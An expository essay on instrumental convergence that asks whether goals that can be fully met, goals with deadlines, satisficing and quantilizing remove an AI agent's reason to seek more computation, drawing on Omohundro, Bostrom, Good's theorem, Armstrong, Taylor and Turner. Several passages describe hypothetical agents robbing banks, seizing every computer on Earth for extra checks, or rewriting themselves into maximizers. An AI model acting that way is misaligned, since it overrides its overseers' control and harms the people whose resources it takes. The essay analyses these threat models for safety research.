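# Final goals for which additional computation is useless or counterproductive

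## The convergence claim and what would count as an exception

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it values as a means to something else. For someone saving for a house, the savings are an instrumental goal and the house is something close to a final goal. People with quite different final goals often share instrumental ones, such as getting money, which helps to buy a house, fund an election campaign or pay for an operation. Writers on artificial intelligence call this overlap instrumental convergence, and they expect it in machines too.

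Computing power is one of the usual examples. An agent that can compute more can compare more plans, predict their results better and find more efficient ways to carry them out, whatever the plans are for. The convergence claim is therefore that additional computation is a useful means to almost any final goal. If the claim is true, people can expect an advanced AI system to seek more hardware even if they know nothing else about its aims.

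The phrase "almost any" leaves room for exceptions. An agent might want only to shut down, to make a fixed number of objects, or to leave the world as it found it. Whether such goals remove the reason to compute is not obvious, and depends on what the claim's proponents asserted and why they believed it.

### The claim and its qualifications

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", including drives to improve themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost all goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds computation to the list, stating that most goals require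 physical and computational resources and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible.

His running example is a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to make its search algorithms more efficient, since it only has to make each improvement once and then benefits from it for the rest of its existence. Because the robot aims to win as many games as possible, there is always another game for which it could use more resources.

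Omohundro called the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He therefore allowed for cases where a designer writes a penalty for resource use into a system's goal, and such cases don't refute his claim.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and stated it at two strengths. When introducing it, he described objectives that are useful for "almost any final goal". His formal definition is weaker and calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The convergence claim stated above is the stronger version. A wide range of goals can still leave out a great many, perhaps most, so an exception may count against the stronger version but not the weaker one.

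Computation appears twice in Bostrom's list of convergent values. It appears under cognitive enhancement as a way to make better decisions, and under resource acquisition, where it can also be part of the outcome the agent wants. For example, an agent might use more hardware to run itself for longer, or to run simulated lives that it values. An agent whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi wants computation in both roles. A goal is an exception to the convergence claim only if the agent has no reason to want more computation in either role.

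Other authors have put the claim more cautiously or more exactly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go no further than "could": additional resources could acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and its constraints. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives "most goals" a precise sense by imagining an agent with randomly generated final goals, where no outcome has a head start over any other. He finds at least an element of truth in the broader claim that power is convergent, though he doubts that this truth always lets anyone predict what an agent will do. (The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad, whom he answers, think that the existing arguments, formal theorems included, fall short of establishing it.)

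### Why free computation cannot hurt an ideal agent

Omohundro's argument relies on expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. An option's expected utility is the average of these numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An expected-utility maximizer picks the option with the highest expected utility. As Tarsney notes, the assumption that an agent does this concerns what it is to pursue goals rationally, and it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

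The model is still an idealization. Omohundro defended it by pointing to what agents lose when they depart from it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off by their own standards. He expected self-improving systems to repair flaws like that. Tarsney uses the model but is sceptical of a related argument, that optimization will eliminate every agent that does not fit it. Bostrom adds that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

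Suppose an ideal agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 0.6 for certain. Option B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so its expected utility is 0.5. If the agent chooses now, it takes A and gets 0.6. If it first runs a computation that reveals what B is worth, it can take B when B is worth 1 and A when B is worth 0. Its expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the computation is worth 0.2.

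All of that gain comes from the half of cases in which the answer changes the choice. If A is worth 0.9, the computation is worth only 0.05. If A is worth 1, the computation is worth nothing, because the agent takes A (or something exactly as good) whatever the answer is. Reliability matters for the same reason. When A is worth 0.6, a computation that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.1, but one that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, since even an answer favouring B does not make B better than A.

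The value never falls below zero in any of these variants, because an agent that computes first can still ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of the general result in 1967, and philosophers call it Good's theorem. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits L. J. Savage and extends the result from agents that learn things for certain to agents whose new information is uncertain.

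The proof compares two quantities. Let k range over the possible answers, P(k) be the probability of each, and EU(a|k) be the expected utility of act a given answer k. Then

maxₐ Σₖ P(k) · EU(a|k) ≤ Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ EU(a|k)

On the left, the agent chooses the single act with the best average value across all answers. On the right, it chooses the best act for each answer, and the values of those acts are averaged. Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxes. If a government that wants to maximize total net income can choose a separate tax regime for each state, the total cannot be lower than under a single national regime, because each state's net income is at least as high.

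### The conditions behind the theorem

Good's theorem is about free information, and Ahmed and Salow take "free" to mean that getting the information uses no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity. If running the computation in the example reduces the agent's payoff by 0.25, the agent ends with 0.55, less than the 0.6 it could have had at once. Similarly, if every outcome loses value while the agent waits, the computation is worth running only if the outcomes keep more than three quarters of their value, since three quarters of 0.8 is 0.6.

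The theorem also requires that the agent place no value, positive or negative, on knowing the answer. Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who prefers the novel for its suspense. Looking up the villain first would spoil the novel and leave only the biography, so a rational reader declines the information even though it is free and perfectly accurate. The example with A and B shows the same effect if A is lowered to 0.4 and B is worth nothing to anyone who knows its value in advance. An agent choosing now takes B, with an expected value of 0.5. Computing B's value first leaves it with A, which is worth 0.1 less.

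An agent can also do worse with more information if other agents respond to how it thinks. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick without any evidence, and has put a dollar in that one. If you pick without thinking, you get the dollar. A friend then offers you a note that names the box with the money and is 90 per cent likely to be right. If you read it, you will follow it, and you can expect 90 cents. You therefore do better without the note, even though it is informative and free. (This verdict assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent judges acts by what they would bring about.) Bostrom lists the same two idealizations when he explains why the value of information is never negative in formal models. The models assume that knowledge has no final value and that agents are not transparent to one another. He thinks that both assumptions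 often fail in the real world.

A stranger failure involves agents who cannot tell exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock face with 60 unmarked positions and a viewer who can tell where the hand is only to within one position. For 60 cents each, the viewer can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the hand is on an odd position or one that pays a dollar if it is on an even position. Before looking, the viewer buys neither, because each bet has a 50% chance of winning and loses 10 cents on average. Suppose the viewer then looks when the hand is on 53. The evidence leaves open 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the viewer buys the bet on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, and the viewer knows this before looking. Some philosophers dispute this description of the evidence, but Ahmed and Salow need only the point that a supposed platitude should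 not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

The last condition is easy to miss. Good's theorem is about observation, not computation. The perfect reasoner of the standard theory already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could use a faster processor only to build or run things. To apply the theorem to computation, one has to treat the unknown result of a calculation as an unknown fact about the world, which the agent can assign probabilities to and then learn. The A and B example does this implicitly. This is a reasonable way to model a limited reasoner, but the guarantee that free computation never hurts then depends on how well the agent estimates what its own calculations will show.

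### How a goal can be an exception

Some of these conditions concern the agent's circumstances or its skill as a reasoner. Others can fail because of what the agent values, and each such failure can make a final goal an exception to the convergence claim. The table applies this second group to the example. Unless a row changes something, A is worth 0.6, B is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the computation uses up nothing the agent values.

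| Why computing does not help | Change to the example | Value of the computation, after costs | A goal that could work this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is left to gain | A is worth 1 | 0 | Make a fixed number of objects |
| The result comes too late | Waiting halves the value of every outcome | −0.2 | Bring something about within the next minute |
| The goal counts computing as a cost | Running the computation subtracts 0.25 | −0.05 | Finish a task with as little energy as possible |
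| The goal concerns the agent's own thinking | A is worth 0.4, and B is worth nothing to an agent that knows its value | −0.1 | Stay ignorant of some fact |

Bostrom arrived at much the same list by asking why a superintelligent agent with no rivals might choose *not* to develop some technology. He answered that it might foresee no use for the technology, development might take too many resources, the agent might discount the future too steeply, or one of its final values might require abstention. He also listed fear of its own future instability and a binding promise made earlier, but these have more to do with the agent's position than with its goal. Omohundro also noticed that goals which refer to the agent itself can have odd effects. An agent that wants its own stored utility function to read zero has reason to rewrite that function, contrary to the usual drive to protect it. He set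 such cases aside as obscure and probably not systems anyone would want to design.

A modest goal does not automatically belong in the table. Bostrom describes an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet. The agent could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out how to use the region better, and to build defences around it. Its goal is confined in space but open-ended, because there is always a slightly better arrangement of the planet to find.

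### Useless and counterproductive computation

Computation is useless to an agent when it has exactly zero value, so the agent has no reason to compute or to refrain. If the value is negative, computation is counterproductive and the agent has a reason to refrain.

Small changes can move the value of a computation away from zero. In the original example, with A worth at least 0.5, a computation that uses up nothing the agent values is worth half the distance between A and 1. With A at 0.999, that is only 0.0005, but the agent will still compute because it loses nothing by doing so. This is why Bostrom thinks that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit. If the same computation lowers the agent's utility by 0.001, however, it is counterproductive. So when a goal leaves the agent with almost nothing to gain, whether more computation is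 useful depends almost entirely on whether computing uses up anything the agent cares about.

Bostrom expects additional resources to keep getting cheaper as technology matures, enough that an agent might find very small gains worth pursuing. This is a good reply to arguments that rely on hardware being expensive. It has much less force against a goal that itself counts computing as bad, because cheaper processors do not change what the agent values.

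"Additional computation" can also mean either more capacity to compute or more actual computing. An agent that can leave a processor idle may be unharmed by owning it, even if running it would be harmful. Owning the processor does harm only if acquiring or keeping it uses resources, merely having it conflicts with the agent's goal, or other agents treat the owner differently for having it.

An agent may refuse to buy more computing power even when more computation would still be useful to it. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle", on which a rational agent divides its resources so that the last unit spent on each use contributes equally to expected utility. His chess robot would stop buying processors once spending the money on chess books would win it more games, but it would still accept a free processor.

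### The goal or the situation

Bostrom gives several cases of agents that do perfectly well without more intelligence. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may be indifferent to its own. The larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal, swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain, for which it has little further need. (He remarks that academics can sometimes observe something similar in colleagues with tenure.)

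In both cases, the agent needs less computation of its own because of its circumstances, not its final goal. The agent with the expert still benefits from the computation in the expert's head, and would need its own again if the expert left. The sea squirt's ends, if it can be said to have any, are the same before and after it settles, but it no longer has to find its way anywhere. Similarly, an agent that arrives after its competitors have taken every resource within reach cannot expand, but its goal may be as open-ended as theirs.

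We can tell whether an agent's goal or its circumstances make computation useless by holding the goal fixed and varying the circumstances. An agent with only one option gains nothing from deliberating, whatever it values, so a single situation in which computation is pointless establishes very little about the goal. Bostrom's definition covers a wide range of situations as well as goals, so for a goal to count as an exception, computation should stay useless or counterproductive across most of the situations an agent with that goal could plausibly face. Goals can therefore be exceptions to different degrees. An agent whose goal has a deadline has good reason to compute when a year remains but none when a second remains. Even an agent that wants only to shut down may need to compute a good deal if someone has locked away its off switch.

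## Goals that can be fully achieved

Making a fixed number of objects looks like the easiest exception to defend, because an agent that has made them has nothing left to gain. Such a goal is satiable, meaning that it has a finite maximum the agent can reach. For example, if an agent's utility is 1 if it makes 32 paperclips that meet a specification and 0 otherwise, no outcome is better for it than making them. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible is open-ended, since the agent could always make more with more wire and machines.

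An upper bound on utility is not enough to make a goal satiable. If an agent's utility is n/(n+1), where n is the number of paperclips it makes, that utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. The thousandth paperclip adds about one millionth to the agent's utility, so the agent still has a reason to make it.

Satiable goals can also be very hard to reach. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes his example of an AI set to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A single correct proof or refutation would complete the task, but nobody knows how much computation finding one would take. One can therefore claim only that, if a satiable goal is easy to reach, the agent needs little computation to reach it and none afterwards.

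Suppose an agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips, and a small workshop would succeed 99 times in 100. No other plan, even one that uses every computer on Earth, can raise the probability of success by more than 0.01. For an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, the same computers might make it possible to produce trillions more.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives an example of over-verification, in which an agent has built the 32 paperclips its goal requires and then uses spare resources to verify that they meet the specification. It runs a second batch of tests to make doubly sure, and then another. Each batch is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised the number to exactly one million paperclips and added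 that the agent might have hallucinated making them or might have false memories of it.

In the book, over-verification is one route to what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, where an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense. The AI doesn't need a desire to take power for this to happen, because it over-verifies when it wants 32 paperclips and slightly doubts that it has made them. Over-verification is therefore not ruled out by the psychologist Steven Pinker's question, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, of why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since being smart is not the same as wanting something.

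Bostrom's argument needs five premises:

1. The agent maximizes expected utility.
2. It is never certain that it has succeeded.
3. However often it has checked, another check could reveal a failure that it could then repair.
4. Checking costs it nothing.
5. It has nothing better to do.

### Which doubts give a reason to check

An agent that updates on evidence in the standard way never becomes certain from a finite number of fallible tests. A real machine might reach certainty through rounding. Suppose the chance of an unnoticed failure starts at 1 in 100 and each check divides it by ten. After fifteen checks it is 10⁻¹⁷, and a computer that stores the chance of success in the usual format, with about 16 significant digits, will round it to exactly 1, so the agent stops. If its programmers had it store the chance of failure instead, it could continue for about 300 more checks. A safety argument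 should not depend on which of these two numbers the programmers chose to store.

The third premise is easier to challenge. As the A and B example showed, a computation has value only if its result could change what the agent does. Checking can't reduce some kinds of doubt. Suppose half of the agent's 1 in 100 doubt concerns bent wire and miscounting, and the other half concerns a memory fault that would make every test appear to succeed. Each check divides the first half by ten but doesn't change the second, so the total approaches 1 in 200. The agent still thinks it may have failed, but this remaining doubt gives it no reason to test again.

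This weakens the version of the argument in *Superintelligence*, because hallucinations and false memories would affect many checks in the same way. Bostrom could reply that an agent with more resources can make its checks less alike. For example, it could build a second machine with a separate memory to count the paperclips. That would help with some memory faults, but not with one that also corrupts the second machine's report when the agent reads it. So there are probably some doubts that no amount of hardware can reduce. Hardware can reduce more ordinary doubts, though never quite to zero, and these are enough to keep the agent checking if checking takes nothing it values.

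A check is also useless if the agent cannot fix the failures it finds. For example, it may have used all the wire, or the goal's deadline may have passed.

An agent that wants *at least* 32 good paperclips can also insure against defects by making spares. If each paperclip independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being defective, a batch of 32 contains no defects about 72 per cent of the time. A batch of 34 contains at least 32 good paperclips 99.5 per cent of the time, and a batch of 36 does so 99.997 per cent of the time. Making spares takes more wire but hardly any more computation. An agent that wants *exactly* 32 cannot do this, because surplus good paperclips would spoil the result. A designer who writes "exactly" to limit production therefore removes an option that needs little computation and leaves the agent with checking.

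### What a check costs

Each check by the agent described earlier divides the chance of failure by ten. We assume that the agent repairs any failure it finds and that achieving the goal is worth 1. The nth check lowers the chance of failure from 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ to 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, so it is worth 9 × 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. The first check is worth 0.009 and the second 0.0009. If checks are free, the agent never stops, because every check is worth more than zero.

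Now suppose each check uses resources worth one billionth of the goal's value. The seventh check is worth nine billionths, so the agent runs it. The eighth is worth nine tenths of a billionth, which is less than the resources it would use, so the agent stops after seven checks, with a one-in-a-billion chance that it has failed without noticing.

How sensitive this is to the cost depends on how quickly the checks lose their value.

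| How the checks work | Checks made at a cost of 10⁻⁹ each | Checks made at a cost of 10⁻¹² each |
|---|---|---|
| Each divides the remaining doubt by ten | 7 | 10 |
| Each halves the remaining doubt | 23 | 33 |
| After n checks, the doubt is 0.01/(n+1) | 3,161 | 99,999 |
| Each divides the doubt by ten but costs ten times as much as the last (the cost shown is for the first check) | 4 | 5 |

In the first row, the agent runs only three more checks when each check takes a thousandth of the resources, so Bostrom's expectation that resources will become much easier to obtain makes little difference. It matters a lot in the third row, where the value of each further check falls slowly and the agent runs about 32 times as many. The last row may better describe an agent that has resolved the easy doubts and needs a new kind of test for each remaining one. Over-verification eventually stops unless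 checks take no resources at all, but it could still use a lot of hardware if each check takes few resources and the value of further checks falls slowly.

The cost of more computation gives an agent a reason to stop only if it affects the agent's own goal. A participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 12* remarks that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stops optimizing, but that cost falls on the owner. An agent that cares only about paperclips will mind the bill only if leaving it unpaid leads to fewer paperclips.

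What such an agent risks by checking depends on what counts as success. If it only needs to have *made* the paperclips, nothing that happens later can undo a success. Suppose that after seven checks it considers seizing every computer on Earth to run one more test, with an even chance of being destroyed in the attempt. If the paperclips were fine, it loses nothing by trying, and if they were not, an even chance of surviving to find and repair the fault is better than no chance. The agent should therefore go ahead unless a safer test is available. A small goal does not prevent the extreme behavior that Bostrom's argument predicts.

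If the paperclips have to go on existing, checking them can be harmful, because a measuring tool may bend one. As in the example, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the batch beyond repair is an expected loss of one billionth of the goal's value. After seven checks, using all the computers on Earth could improve the agent's position by at most another billionth. The agent should seize them for further tests only if the attempt has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it the paperclips, and the attempt is risky because people tend to resist having their computers taken. But this agent also has another reason to gather resources, because paperclips can rust and other people can take them.

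(A designer can also make resource use itself count against the agent, but that changes the goal into one of a different kind.)

The last premise is that the agent has nothing better to do. People rarely check that a front door is locked more than twice, because they have somewhere to go. An agent that wants 32 paperclips and also wants to calculate digits of pi would stop checking early too, but it would then use its computers to calculate pi, so its demand for computation would be no smaller. Adding more satiable goals doesn't obviously reduce that demand either, because an agent that wants 32 paperclips, a watch and a good coat has three things to verify. Adding a goal that large-scale checking would interfere with would reduce it, even if the agent cared very little about that goal, because by the eighth check it has so little left to gain from checking again.

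### Goals confined to one place

Limiting where an agent's goal applies is different from limiting how much it wants. Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet still wants outside resources for planning and defence, and he expects them to take little effort to acquire. Once the agent can build a self-reproducing space probe, building and launching one is worthwhile because the probe's descendants will gather the resources.

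The case for more computers depends on how hard it is to find the best arrangement, and the size of the region is a poor guide to that. Sixty books can stand on a shelf in about 8 × 10⁸¹ orders, more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent can put them in alphabetical order with a few hundred comparisons, but finding the order that would most please the library's readers is much harder. A best order must exist, since there are finitely many, but the agent may never know that it has found it. Only this second goal gives the agent a lasting use for computers. Bostrom's agent wants the best use of an entire planet, which is surely more like the second goal.

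Defences make sense only if the agent wants something to last, but then they can be worth far more than another round of checks. Suppose a box of paperclips has a one-in-a-billion chance of being destroyed each year. Over a billion years, the chance of losing it is about 63 per cent. Cutting the yearly risk by a factor of ten reduces that to about 10 per cent. So an agent that wants its 32 paperclips to survive for a very long time could still gain a great deal from resources, even though its goal is limited in both amount and place.

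How much of this gain requires computation depends on the threat. Preventing rust may take only a sealed container, while outwitting an intelligent rival might take as much computing power as the agent can get. Expansion can also create threats, since self-reproducing probes might malfunction or come under someone else's control. An agent that cares only about one planet would have to weigh that danger against the protection the probes offer. It might decide not to expand, but the limited scope of its goal doesn't guarantee that.

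### Settling for good enough

All of this assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, so that any net gain is a reason to act. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often satisfice instead. A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold and does not look for the best one.

A satisficer is easy to confuse with a maximizer whose utility is capped. Suppose the target is nine paperclips. A satisficer that judges options by their expected number of paperclips will accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹, because the expected number is ten. A maximizer that gets no extra utility beyond nine paperclips values this gamble at almost nothing and prefers to make nine for certain. The capped maximizer has a satiable goal, and Bostrom's argument applies to it in full. The satisficer may have an open-ended goal that it pursues with limited effort.

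In the example with repeated checks, a satisficer that accepts a 99 per cent chance of success has no reason to check. At a threshold of 99.999 per cent, it runs three checks. It would check forever only if it required complete certainty. If its stopping rule simply compares its current estimate with the threshold, it also avoids the regress that some people worry about, in which it must verify that it is 99.999 per cent sure, then verify that, and so on.

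The philosopher Stuart Armstrong nonetheless doubts that satisficers are safer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, compares two worlds, one with an agent that maximizes some utility function U and one with an agent that satisfices it:

E(U, given a maximizer of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U)

The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the world with the maximizer is at least as good by the standard of U. (Armstrong sets aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own code. It could work out a complicated plan to reach its threshold, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer work out the plan. If the rewriting is simple, the second option may be easier.

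Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no incentive to change, which seems right. Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is often acceptable to a satisficer, but a satisficer accepts many options, so the inequality doesn't show that it *wants* this one, as his title claims. The argument is stronger when the agent is below its threshold and can reach it only by rewriting itself.

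In one reader's example, Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, and she is about to go on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes to a second round, where she can accept nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected total before the toss is then 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect nine overall, so Sally has a reason to turn herself into a maximizer before the toss.

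One reply to Armstrong is that Sally should choose a whole strategy instead of one move at a time. She would then plan to refuse the nine paperclips and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong thought this supported his argument, because a satisficer that chooses between strategies would act like a maximizer. It does in this example, because only the best strategy meets the target. When several strategies meet the target, the satisficer can still choose a modest one.

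A satisficer is as free to choose an immodest plan as a modest one because, as one reader pointed out, the definition doesn't specify how it chooses between two ways of meeting its goal. Building a huge computer to check the paperclips, or a separate machine that maximizes on its behalf and keeps running after the target is met, is as acceptable to it as doing nothing. It doesn't need more computation in such cases, but it may acquire some depending on how it breaks ties, so a safe satisficer would need a rule for breaking them.

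A participant in the same discussion considers adding a requirement that the agent's expected utility must never fall below the threshold once it has reached it. Such an agent has a reason to blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information. Further checking is counterproductive even when it uses no resources, since it might lower the estimate.

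### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing among many options that are good enough. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, γ, which gives the probability of each possible action, for example how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, with their probabilities under γ scaled up to add to one. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. At q = 1 the rule imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches maximization.

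MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's main guarantee. The expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the expected cost of relying on γ itself, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most a hundred times. The reason is that the scaling multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If c(a) is the cost of action a, and no cost is negative, then

Σₐ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ γ(a) · c(a)

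where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the costs are. If the base distribution gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of covering the Earth with paperclip-checking computers, a 0.1-quantilizer does it with a chance of at most one in a hundred billion. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on how far it raises the probability of any action achieves more expected utility, a result that *when to use quantilization* explains.

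To see how this affects over-verification, suppose that half of all people making 32 paperclips wouldn't check them, a quarter would check once, an eighth would check twice, and so on. The average is one check. If checks are free, more of them are always better, so the top tenth of this distribution consists of people who check at least three times. A 0.1-quantilizer imitating them runs 4.25 checks on average. That is more than most people would do, but the agent has only about one chance in 100,000 of running twenty or more. A maximizer choosing from the same distribution would never stop checking.

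Taylor's rule also gives a partial answer to Armstrong. MIRI points out that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If people hardly ever respond to a paperclip order by building a superhuman optimizer, a quantilizer that imitates them will hardly ever do it either. This protection is only as good as γ, however. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. In repeated decisions, the factor in the bound multiplies, so an agent that separately quantilizes ten decisions in a row, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under γ.

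*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the more basic objection that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model supplying its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful, and adds that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. A simple way to find an action in the top 1 per cent is to generate about a hundred and keep the best. An agent that follows such a rule might have no reason to build a planet-sized computer but still need a hundred times as much computation as imitation.

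### Whether gentler rules still favour power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) pose a more general challenge in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They prove that many decision rules, including satisficing and one form of quantilizing, lead an agent to keep its options open for most of the utility functions it could have. The proof relies on these rules being retargetable, which means that rearranging which outcome gets which utility can change the agent's choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

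They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once to a ghost, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and death has each value in two of them. The satisficer in the table picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. The last column shows an agent that ignores utilities.

| Utility of dying at once | Chance that a maximizer survives | Chance that a satisficer survives | Chance that a random chooser survives |
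|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli compare the number of orders in which survival is more likely than death with the number in which death is more likely. The count is four to two for the maximizer and two to none, with four ties, for the satisficer, so satisficing doesn't remove the tendency towards survival. They also show that if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, the orders that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller set by at least n to one.

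The last column shows how weak a claim about the agent's motives this is. A random chooser survives more often than not in all six orders, and Turner and Tadepalli give random choice as one of their own examples. Nobody would say that it seeks survival. There are two ways to live and one way to die, and the average chance of surviving across the six orders is two thirds for all three agents. The theorem is a good reason to reject the idea that an agent becomes harmless as soon as it stops maximizing. It doesn't show that a satisficer will work to acquire computers in the way that Bostrom's paperclip-maker would. (Power here means access to many possible outcomes, so computing hardware counts only insofar as it provides that.)

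Their result about quantilizers also assumes that the base distribution γ gives every option the same probability. Taylor hoped that γ would give bizarre actions, such as seizing resources, a low probability, which a uniform distribution doesn't do. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a quantilizer that imitates careful people would gather resources.

A result about most utility functions also allows exceptions, and Turner and Tadepalli give one. If designers reward an agent in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* only for being in its starting position, any reasonable training method will teach it to stay put. They argue that a method good enough to be useful could also train the agent to finish the game if designers rewarded that instead. They list other limits, including that their results are less worrying when retargeting changes only an agent's immediate actions and not the final outcomes.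 Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the wider argument from instrumental convergence that such theorems contribute to.

### Aiming for a range

A designer can also set a target range, so that overshooting counts as failure. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), an agent evaluates outcomes by several measures and tries to bring their expected totals within a target region, called an aspiration set. It never combines the measures into a single score to maximize. When many plans would meet this target, the agent chooses among them using performance and safety criteria. This gives its designers some control over a choice that an ordinary satisficer leaves open.

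For a goal that either succeeds or fails, the expected value is the probability of success. Suppose the agent with the workshop aims for a probability between 98 and 99.5 per cent and starts at 99 per cent. A single check, followed by any necessary repair, would raise the probability to 99.9 per cent, which is above the range. Checking would then be counterproductive even if it used no resources.

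Upper limits have a cost of their own. A participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 12* suggested allowing an AI to be between 89 and 95 per cent certain of its result. The same workshop would already be too reliable for that range, so an agent that took the range literally would have to make its own success less likely, perhaps by damaging some of the paperclips. A designer would need to know roughly how well an ordinary attempt goes before setting the limit. (How trained language models handle target levels is a separate, empirical matter.)

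How the agent chooses among acceptable plans also affects when it can stop searching. It can stop at the first plan that passes a fixed safety test, but if it looks for the *safest* plan in the range, it is maximizing again. It could then search as long as it would for the best arrangement of a planet, just to find a slightly safer way to make 32 paperclips.

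## Goals with deadlines or steep time discounting

An agent will keep testing its 32 paperclips for years only if it still cares about finding a faulty one. A goal that loses value with time might remove that concern and make slow projects, such as building a data center, pointless. Whether it does depends on exactly what role time plays in the goal.

Suppose an agent has to make one batch of paperclips. With a fixed deadline, the batch is worth 1 if it exists by noon on Friday and 0 if it comes later, so finishing on Tuesday is no better than finishing on Thursday. An agent that wants to finish as soon as possible prefers Tuesday to Thursday, but also prefers next year to never. Under exponential discounting, the batch loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. With a discount half-life of one day, a batch on Wednesday is worth half as much as a batch on Tuesday. An agent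 that cares only about its next step gives no weight to anything after it.

### As soon as possible

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The agent has no need to hoard resources or improve its own cognition, and doing either would be irrational because you would wait longer for your milk. For an agent in a hurry, the main drawback of acquiring anything is the time it takes. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, he writes, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

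Some computation is useful even for this errand. If the trip takes 20 minutes and ten seconds of planning would find a route that saves a minute, the agent should plan. More generally, suppose that the work would take a time N, and that the agent can first spend a time d on computing, after which the work goes k times as fast. Computing first is worthwhile when

d + N/k < N, or equivalently d < N(1 − 1/k)

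If fetching milk takes 20 minutes, computation can save at most 20 minutes, so the agent will never compute for longer than that before the milk arrives. If it knows how long each plan will take, it picks the one that finishes first, whether it minds delay a lot or only a little.

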